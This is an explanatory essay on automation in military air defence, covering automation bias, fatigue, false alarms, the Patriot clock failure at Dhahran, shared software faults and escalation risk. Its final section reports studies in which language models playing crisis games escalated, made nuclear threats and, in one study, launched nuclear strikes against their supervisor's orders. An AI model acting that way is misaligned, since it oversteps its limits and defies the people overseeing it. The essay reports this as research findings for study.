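A medical study looked at a task closer to searching a screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel by video, before and after their clinics introduced software that marks suspicious areas. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. If the software was responsible, it made experienced doctors worse at searching without it within a few months.

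Forces can maintain such skills by having crews work some watches without the machine. This brings back some of the fatigue errors the machine was supposed to remove, so it is best done on quiet watches or in a simulator.

### Soldiers, the public and wrong advice

Most of these volunteers were students or civilians, and military people might treat a machine's advice differently. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, began by surveying 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. A supposed AI system or human analyst then usually offered an opinion, right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

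People who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25 percent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to know where it goes wrong. But their figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure error alone. The survey also compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned, so it did not test whether a short course on AI would make a novice more trusting, as the pattern suggests it might.

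*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who had done the same task, were no older than 25 and had been to university. The main analysis covered trials with AI advice on the easier pictures, where people could see enough to verify the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the survey group did so in 9 percent. These rates include many trials where the advice was correct and so could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group.

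Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the gap. Cadets take courses on decision-making and on working with AI. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the comparison group. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the public. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of who gets into West Point. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

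Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of the trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to count as rejections some cases in which people kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. It covers 516 trials by cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy picture with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 pictures × 4 of the 9 versions).

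The experiment tested whether people follow a machine's bad advice, but not the other half of automation bias, which is missing something because the machine gave no alert. The second error is the greater danger on a long watch, where an operator may come to assume that no alert means no missile. Nobody in these surveys was short of sleep or responsible for a real aircraft. The cadets' results are a good sign that soldiers need not be unusually gullible, but they are weak evidence about how a watch officer performs at the end of a night shift.

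### A machine that acts only on a lapse

People can also do the work themselves while a machine monitors them. The US Air Force has monitored its F-16 pilots this way since 2014 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it later added to the F-35. Flying into the ground had been a leading cause of death among F-16 pilots.

The pilot flies the aircraft normally. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and keeps calculating the last moment at which a pull-up would still clear the ground. If the pilot has done nothing by then, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard, and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

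In 2016 a trainee F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft went into a steep dive, and his instructor called on him to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive while he was still coming round. By the early 2020s, the system had saved more than ten F-16 pilots, according to published counts. These counts are better evidence than most claims about military automation, because investigators can calculate from recorded flight data whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. They do not show how many of the pilots were tired. The known causes of these incidents include loss of consciousness, disorientation and fixing on a target for too long.

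The arrangement avoids several of the problems Bainbridge described. Pilots do not have to supervise the machine, and they stay in practice because they do the flying. The system also steps in so late that a pilot would be unwise to rely on it routinely to pull up. If it acts by mistake, the usual result is a few seconds of unwanted climbing.

The decision is also unusually easy for a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground. Mountains are fixed and easy to identify, and almost no pilot wants to hit one, so failing to pull up in the last second is nearly always a lapse. In air defence, crews often hold fire deliberately. A crew that has not fired at an approaching aircraft may be asleep, or may have recognised it as an airliner. A machine that fired whenever the crew did not would fire in both cases.

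A machine can respond more safely to an operator's lapse. It could sound an alarm if nobody acknowledges an approaching track within ten seconds, then call a second officer, and launch chaff as a last resort.

International rules require most large merchant ships to carry a bridge alarm that the officer on watch must reset every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting. If he does not, it sounds on the bridge and then alerts another officer. The alarm is good at detecting an officer who has fallen asleep, but one who is awake and daydreaming can press the button without looking out of the window. An alarm tied to a particular contact is harder to reset without paying attention, because the officer has to respond to the contact he might have missed. This kind of alarm works only for contacts that the machine has detected.

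## False alarms and failures in unforeseen conditions

Designers often set alarms to report almost anything suspicious, to miss as few threats as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, this "fail-safe approach" explains why almost all safety-related workplaces have so many false alarms. People then have to find the few real alarms among them. Like Patriot's automatic mode, machines can also be brittle, failing suddenly in conditions their designers did not expect.

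### Sensitivity and threshold

An automatic detector usually gives each track a score for how closely it resembles a threat, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Threats tend to score higher than harmless tracks, but the scores overlap because a descending jet can resemble a missile. Sensitivity, the d′ of signal detection theory, measures how far apart the two groups of scores are. Better radar or software raises sensitivity and can reduce both misses and false alarms. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

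If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, rearranging the formula for d′ gives the false-alarm rate F that comes with any detection rate H:

*z(F) = z(H) − d′*

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, simulated a detector that searched sonar images for naval mines. They set it at two thresholds, with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.00) at each. At the higher threshold, it missed 22 percent of the mines and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the images without one. At the lower threshold, it missed 10 percent of the mines but raised false alarms on 24 percent of the images without one. It classified 83 percent of the images correctly at both thresholds.

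When threats are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. A hypothetical air defence system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 2 are hostile. It catches 95 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Its d′ is about 3.7, far better than the mine detector's. On average it still raises 1.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms are true. The table shows the same system at two other thresholds.

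| Threshold | Threats caught | Harmless tracks flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 1.60 | 2 | 43% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 1.90 | 20 | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 8.5% | 1.98 | 85 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 60 false alarms for every extra threat caught, and lowering it from middle to low adds about 800. A commander who orders the crew to "miss nothing" is asking for the low threshold, shown in the bottom row of the table. Only a more sensitive detector can catch as many threats with fewer false alarms.

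False alarms outnumber true ones mainly because threats are rare. In the mine experiment, half of the images contained a mine, so 87 percent of the alarms were true at the higher threshold. With two mines in every 1,000 images, the same detector would raise about 75 false alarms for every true one. Warnings of nuclear attack are the extreme case, since none has ever been true.

For the same reason, a single accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. At the middle threshold, the invented system labels 98 percent of tracks correctly, but a broken system that never raised an alarm would get 99.8 percent right.

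Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier work suggesting that an aid can be worse than none if it is right less than 70 to 75 percent of the time. In their own experiment, volunteers sorted shapes into two categories. An aid that was right half the time slowed them down, and one that was right 82 percent of the time did not make them faster. The 70 to 75 percent threshold may hold for tasks like this, where both answers are common. It is little use to a crew watching for rare threats, because a detector can easily exceed it while nearly all its alarms are false.

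### What a checker adds and loses

Forces usually have a person check alarms before anyone fires. Suppose a rested checker passes 90 percent of the system's true alarms and 10 percent of its false ones, while a tired checker passes 75 percent of the true alarms and 20 percent of the false ones. The figures are again per 1,000 tracks.

| | True alarms passed | False alarms passed | Share that are true | Threats let through |
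|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 1.90 | 20 | 9% | 0.10 |
| With a rested checker | 1.71 | 2 | 46% | 0.29 |
| With a tired checker | 1.43 | 4 | 26% | 0.58 |

The rested checker stops 90% of the false alarms but almost triples the number of threats that get through. Tiredness doubles both the misses and the remaining false alarms. Even the tired checker prevents 16 wrong shots per 1,000 tracks if the system would otherwise fire at everything it flags.

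Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with a wrong shot. The rested checker prevents about 95 wrong shots for each extra threat let through, and the tired one prevents about 34. If a commander considers a missed threat 50 times as bad as a wrong shot, the check is worth having only when the checker is rested. A commander might prefer automatic fire to an exhausted officer's veto when a missile is heading for a crowded ship, but even an exhausted officer is likely to be worth keeping in airspace full of airliners.

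Smith and colleagues also measured how well the sonar operators in their overnight experiment checked the machine's cues. When rested, the operators accepted 78 percent of the correct cues and 27 percent of the wrong ones, which is closer to the invented tired checker than to the rested one. After midnight they accepted 83 and 21 percent, and the next morning 81 and 23 percent. They checked no worse when tired, although practice may again have hidden some of the harm from fatigue. Planners need evidence from the particular task before assuming either that fatigue will ruin the check or that a rested person will catch nearly everything.

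The calculation also assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the system's, which is often untrue. A jet that looks like a missile to the software may also look like one to an officer viewing the same radar data. If the checker passed half of the false alarms for this reason, 10 would get through instead of 2, and only 15 percent of the alarms passed would be true.

People can also copy the machine's error. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people to search a room containing 48 objects for one they had just been shown. Some wore a headset that displayed an arrow to the object, a small map of its position or a picture of it. For one group, the headset indicated the wrong object in 17 percent of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture when they were right, but people were more likely to follow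 the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong. People have to compare a picture with several objects, which gives them a chance to notice the mistake, whereas an arrow leads them straight to one object.

A display that makes the machine's answer easier to use can weaken the check on it. Showing the checker evidence from another source, such as a flight plan or a second sensor, would do more to make the checker's errors independent of the machine's than adding another officer at the same screen.

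### Whether people stop responding

The checker in the calculation responds to the hundredth alarm of the night in the same way as the first. But many psychologists expect people to respond more slowly, or stop responding, when most alarms are false. USS Stark's operator did this when he silenced his alarm.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and frequent false alarms weaken it. Reliance means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent, and frequent misses weaken that. A low alarm threshold produces many false alarms and few misses, so a crew can reasonably come to disbelieve the alarm when it sounds and also stop watching while it is silent.

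#### Nurses and their monitors

Hospitals provide some of the most detailed evidence from real work, because patient monitors raise many alarms that need no action. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses in a children's hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, or about one in 235, and the nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes.

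The nurses responded to some alarms faster than others. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that they responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They took 11.7 minutes if the child's family was in the room and 6.3 if not, presumably because they expected relatives to call for help. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6.

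The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), an earlier pilot, had found slower responses after more needless alarms. Bonafide suggested that long-term exposure may matter more than exposure over a couple of hours. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes, half the time their more experienced colleagues took, which fits his suggestion. But experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait.

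Time on duty had a clearer effect, with nurses' response time rising 15 percent with each hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond eight hours into the shift as at the start. Bonafide and colleagues used hours on shift as their measure of physical and mental fatigue. If the same holds on a warship, an alarm does not end the problem of tired watchkeepers, because somebody still has to respond to it.

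#### Air traffic controllers and others

Air traffic controllers do a job closer to air defence, and their computers warn them when two aircraft may come too close or one is too low. False and unnecessary warnings are common. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in centres handling aircraft between airports.

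Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, 47 percent of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or to respond late. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they were following the aircraft themselves. This is good evidence that experienced people can cope with many false alarms, but it applies best to crews who still do their own watching, because a crew that has handed the watching to a machine can't anticipate its alarms in the same way.

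*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much worse system in West Africa. Over 11 months it raised 315 conflict alerts, of which 313 were false. In 229 cases, the computer combined radar and satellite-based positions incorrectly, showed one aircraft as two and warned of a conflict between them. Seven of the 26 controllers surveyed said they suppressed the alerts. The other 19 said they still analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and most of the 26 said the false alerts added to their workload. No accident followed, but two true alerts are too few to show whether the controllers who suppressed alerts would have missed a real conflict.

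Laboratory results are mixed too. The 70 volunteers in the experiment by Knocton and colleagues responded no more slowly when the mine detector raised twice as many false alarms. Those who had not been told its false-alarm rate became more willing to report mines themselves, rather than ignoring the detector. Those who knew the rate were more consistent in how readily they reported mines, and trusted the detector more. However, most of its alarms were true, so the volunteers had little reason to ignore it. The detector may not have helped them either, since after some practice they were right 84 percent of the time without it and 81 or 82 percent with it.

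*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews similar disagreements about collision warnings in cars. Several simulator studies found that drivers complied less with warnings when false alarms were frequent, while others found about the same compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one study, drivers benefited from an unreliable system because those who had learned to ignore it were less affected when it missed a hazard.

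People can also stop responding for reasons unrelated to the detector. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent to smartphones. Civilians at first moved quickly to shelter, then responded less as the war went on. The accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline, and the response was weakest where people had lived under a state of emergency longest. Another version of the study, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimated that people's responses prevented 35 to 45 percent of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response could have prevented a further 8 to 15 percent of casualties in later periods. A more accurate detector might not have restored the response of people worn down by months of war, and the same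 could be true of soldiers.

These studies do not establish a fixed number of false alarms that a crew can tolerate. People seem to cope when they have another way to judge which alarms matter, such as a distinctive tone or their own view of the traffic. Military crews often have neither the time nor the information to make that judgement, so laboratory findings of slower responses may apply to them more than the reassuring results from air traffic control. Separate tones for the most dangerous contacts would be a simple precaution.

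### The clock at Dhahran

Some machines perform worse the longer they run, even though they do not get tired. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the strike also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot was fired at the Scud. The Patriot battery protecting the air base had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

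GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit of the failure, describes how the system identifies a Scud. When the radar detects an object that may be a Scud, the computer calculates where a Scud would appear next. It filters out radar data from outside that area, which is called the range gate. If the object appears within the range gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and can engage it.

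To place the range gate, the computer needs the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. The lost time added up:

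*Time error in seconds ≈ 0.0034 × hours of running*

*Shift of the range gate = time error × missile speed*

The table gives GAO's figures, which imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second.

| Hours of running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

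After 8 hours, the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20 percent, which put the missile off centre and made the system less likely to track it. After about 20 hours, the shift reached 50 percent and the system could no longer track a Scud. A tired operator usually gets worse gradually and may still notice an obvious threat, but the Patriot battery had probably been unable to track any Scud for more than three days.

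The failure is a clear case of brittleness. Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. A rounding error that would have been harmless in the intended conditions became fatal because the system ran for so long and its targets flew so fast.

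The US Army's Patriot office learned of the fault two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders refused to, fearing the recorders might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

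GAO reports that officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the assumption that nobody would run a Patriot for so long, which kept the correction from getting priority. The same assumption weakened the one remedy that needed no transport, restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. On 21 February the Patriot office warned crews about "very long run times", but did not specify a limit. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have limited the shift to about 55 metres and taken the battery out of action for less than five minutes a day.

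Restarting would have given the battery a chance to fire at the Scud, but a hit was not guaranteed, since experts disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed. Restarting the machine was also much easier than resting a person. It took ninety seconds and cleared the accumulated error completely, and the new software removed the cause. But an exhausted operator usually feels somewhat sleepy, whereas the Patriot crew could not tell that anything was wrong without a recorder or a precise warning.

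### Changed surroundings and deliberate deception

Detection models that learn from examples can fail in unfamiliar conditions because some of the patterns they use to tell objects apart in their training images may depend on the season, the light or the camera. Maven's accuracy in recognising tanks fell by half in snow.

Ordinary conditions can greatly affect how well automated road cameras work. *Evaluation of Machine Vision-Based Automated Detection of Freeway Incidents*, a field test published in 2026, compared three systems that report stopped vehicles and pedestrians to traffic managers. The table gives each system's false-alert rate.

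| Incident and traffic | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, off-peak | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| Stopped vehicle, peak | 44% | 58% | 79% |
| Pedestrian, off-peak | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Pedestrian, peak | 67% | 60% | 0% |

Stop-and-start driving in heavy traffic was a major cause of the false alerts. System 3 was the worst at one task and the best at the other, so a buyer could not have predicted its performance on pedestrians from its performance on vehicles. A false-alert rate of zero is useful only if the system still detects enough pedestrians.

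The rates exclude one camera in Broward County, Florida, because reflections and glare at night caused so many of its false alerts. Excluding it made the comparison between systems fairer, but a force that bought a system based on these rates would still have to use it at night, and an enemy would have good reason to approach through the glare.

Unlike traffic, an enemy tries to deceive the camera. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test in which engineers working for DARPA spent several days training a system to detect people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. The Marines then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. Even a half-asleep sentry would probably have noticed the moving box, but the system had been trained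 to recognise people walking, not people in boxes.

This was a small, informal test of an older system. Engineers could add boxes to the training data, but the enemy would then look for another disguise. An official at US Central Command said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a parked aircraft with tyres on its wings, a disguise Russia had used on some of its bombers.

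Decoys cause the opposite error by making the machine report threats that are not there. Suppose decoys replace 20 of the harmless tracks in the earlier example of 1,000, and the system flags 95 percent of the decoys. False alarms rise from about 20 to 39, and the share of alarms that are true falls from 9 to 5 percent. Firing at a decoy harms nobody directly, but it uses up a missile the crew may need for a real attack. Raising the alarm threshold would not help much, because a good decoy scores as high as a real missile.

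Decoys also fool people. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots attacked some of the dummy tanks and guns that Serbian forces had set out. Using both people and machines helps because a trick designed for one may not work on the other. A cardboard box hides a Marine from a badly trained model, while a thermal camera can reveal a camouflaged soldier whom a sentry would overlook. This benefit is lost if the person sees only what the machine has selected.

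### One fault in every copy

Every copy of a program contains the same defects, so one fault can make many units fail in the same way at once, even if each is more reliable than the crew it replaced. The IFF fault on USS Gettysburg was present across the fleet.

If ten air defence crews each had a 1 percent chance of firing at a friendly aircraft on any night, and their mistakes were independent, the expected number of wrong shots would be 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a night. If all ten units instead used automatic software with a shared defect, they would all fire wrongly whenever conditions triggered it. With a 0.2 percent chance of that each night, the expected number would be 10 × 0.002, or 0.02 a night.

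| Over 500 nights | Ten separate crews | Ten copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong shots | 50 | 10 |
| How they occur | Nearly always one at a time | All ten on one night |
| Chance of two or more on a given night | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The software makes a fifth as many wrong shots in total. But after one crew fires wrongly, a commander can investigate and warn the other nine, whereas the shared software fault may cause all ten units to fire before anyone understands the first report. A force might reasonably accept more errors overall to avoid losing ten aircraft in one night, although if each wrong shot kills one person, the families of the 40 extra victims would have good reason to object.

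Shared faults also weaken overlapping coverage, the usual protection against misses. If two batteries watch the same route and each independently misses 10 percent of missiles, only 1 percent will get past both. That figure rises to 10 percent if a shared fault makes them miss the same missiles. Patriot batteries elsewhere had the same defective clock as the one at Dhahran, though each battery's error depended on how long it had been running.

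The comparison somewhat favours human crews, because their mistakes are not fully independent either. Crews learn from the same manuals, follow the same orders, lose sleep during the same long attack and become more willing to fire after the same loss. Ten crews will still rarely make the same mistake in the same minute, but the chance of several errors on a bad night is higher than the table shows.

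Using two different programs, with five units on each, would limit the damage. If each program had its own 0.2 percent chance of failure, the expected number of wrong shots would stay at 0.02 a night, but they would usually come five at a time. The force would have to pay for two programs and train crews on both. The programs might also share faults even if different people wrote them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students had written separately for a simplified missile defence problem. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem hard.

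One correction can repair a software fault in every copy, which is much faster than correcting the habits of ten crews. But sending a correction everywhere at once risks making every unit fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Installing updates in a few units first would reveal some such faults before they spread, but the other units would keep the old defect for longer, as the battery at Dhahran did.

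The 0.2 percent in the example also holds only if the defect is triggered by chance. An enemy who discovers the defect can trigger it on the night of an attack.

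## How automated fire could outrun human control in a crisis

A false alarm in an air defence system usually leads to one wrong shot at most. If two countries are close to war, that shot could set off the other side's automatic weapons. No war is known to have begun this way, so the evidence comes from reasoning, comparisons with other fast systems, and games.

### How one mistake spreads

Imagine two hostile warships 25 kilometres apart, both with automatic fire switched on.

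1. The first ship's radar mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, and the ship fires an interceptor at it.
2. The second ship's system detects a launch in its direction, labels it an attack and fires two missiles at the first ship.
3. The first ship's system detects two missiles, which are real. It tries to shoot them down and also fires at the ship that launched them.
4. The second ship's system detects that attack and responds in the same way.

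The labels in steps 1 and 2 are wrong, but every label from step 3 onwards is correct. Better identification software could prevent the exchange but could not end it. To end it, somebody has to find out that the original signal was false and persuade both sides to stop.

If each reply takes two seconds and people need five minutes to work out what happened, then:

*Replies before people intervene = human delay ÷ time per reply = 300 ÷ 2 = 150*

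People could realistically take five minutes to order a halt to automated fire. When USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, and the staff only had to stop their own side.

Many responses would provoke no reply. If each response has the same chance, p, of provoking another, the average number of responses, counting the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − p). That gives 2 responses if p is 50 percent, 10 if it is 90 percent and 100 if it is 99 percent. A person who blocks even a few responses can therefore greatly shorten a long exchange. In a real crisis, p would probably rise after the first deaths.

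### Scharre and Horowitz's argument

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz expect competition to push armed forces towards automatic fire even if commanders would rather keep people involved. Each side speeds up because it fears an enemy that decides faster. Chinese scholars call the result, fighting too fast for people to control, a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Accidents that happen in any military operation, such as friendly fire, could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone could intervene.

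Automated fire poses other risks besides speed. A machine keeps to its rules even when they no longer make sense, whereas a human officer can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". The other side may not be able to tell whether a machine's shot was an accident or a deliberate message from the country's leaders. Commanders also cannot recall a weapon that has lost its radio link. Scharre and Horowitz accept that human forces have had the same trouble. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because news travelled slowly.

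### The stock-market crash of May 2010

Scharre often compares this danger to a "flash crash", a sudden fall in prices caused by trading programs reacting to one another. In an interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he asked whether there could be a "flash war" that escalates in the same way.

The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced it to an investment firm that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which made trading heavier still. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's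 software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Other researchers dispute how much the firm's program contributed.

The comparison holds for how the crash grew. Each program followed a rule that seemed sensible to its owner, but the programs caused damage by reacting to one another. Testing any one program alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

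The comparison with the 2010 flash crash holds less well for how such an event ends. The exchange could pause every trader at once, and the authorities cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards. Regulators later added circuit breakers that halt trading in a single share if its price moves too fast. Battlefields have no such safeguards, as CNAS (2018) points out, and deaths cannot be undone.

Weapons also have limits that trades do not. A US destroyer has at most 96 vertical launch cells, and 150 replies would require at least 75 missiles from each ship. Even a fast missile needs about 28 seconds to cross the 25 kilometres between the ships, so if each system replied only after a missile had hit, five minutes would allow about 10 replies instead of 150. A system that replies as soon as it detects a launch does not have to wait, so the rule for when to fire back affects the pace of the exchange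 more than the speed of the computer does.

Jamming is closer to trading, because it takes effect almost at once and a jammer does not run out of ammunition. It could also cut the radio link a commander would rely on to order a cease-fire.

### Three false nuclear warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and decided within about six minutes that there was no attack.

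On 3 June 1980, US displays showed 2 incoming missiles and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the displays at different headquarters disagreed and the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip had been replacing zeros with 2s in the missile count. It caused another false warning three days later.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. It had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before he had any confirmation. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

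In 1979 and 1980, delay gave people time to consult a second source. Software could do this too, if it were connected to the other sensors and barred from acting without them. Petrov's reasoning about how an enemy would start a nuclear war is harder to program. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, asks whether an AI system would have made the same judgement or launched a counterattack. It would have waited if its rules required confirmation from radar, but not if they let it act on satellite warnings alone.

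None of these cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often people would make the right decision. Petrov could not have launched a missile himself, and his superiors might have waited even if he had reported a real attack. The officers also had more time than most air defence crews. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so a six-minute check was possible. A ship's crew with 17 seconds to decide could not have made the same check.

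### RAND's wargame

RAND explored these dangers in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and its allies had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body.

Early in the game, the United States and Japan held an exercise and set their ships' missile defences to fire without approval. China only watched. Later, on the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players could not see why. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down unmanned ones. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine,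 causing the first deaths. China replied with a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew after taking losses.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda gives more weight to the players' difficulty in understanding a machine's decisions and their readiness to attack uncrewed craft. He does not describe a rapid exchange between machines like that between the two imaginary warships. The automatic missile defences, which were the weapons most like those in use today, provoked no escalation in the game.

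Fukuda also reports RAND's view that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but were left reacting to China's moves as a result. A government that keeps people in charge may therefore have to accept some military disadvantage.

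RAND's game might have gone differently with other players. When a game is run only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players made their decisions, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The game is useful evidence that such misunderstandings are possible, but it cannot show how likely they are.

### Crisis games between language models

Researchers can run many more games by replacing the players with language models, as Rivera and colleagues did in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful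 actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, a problem that stronger reasoning did not solve.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in games covering more than 300 turns. All three models made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often, and all-out nuclear war was rare. No model made even a symbolic concession when losing.

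Payne's games also included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 chose 725 in one case and 950 in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000, or all-out war. These cases come closest to the danger that Scharre and Horowitz describe, because neither player had chosen all-out war. But in the second case, the model had already chosen to escalate so far that a single accident could cause it.

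In simpler games with four models, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that having several rivals instead of two raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Letting the players communicate reduced the number of wars in which both sides chose to strike first. The remaining wars were more often one-sided attacks.

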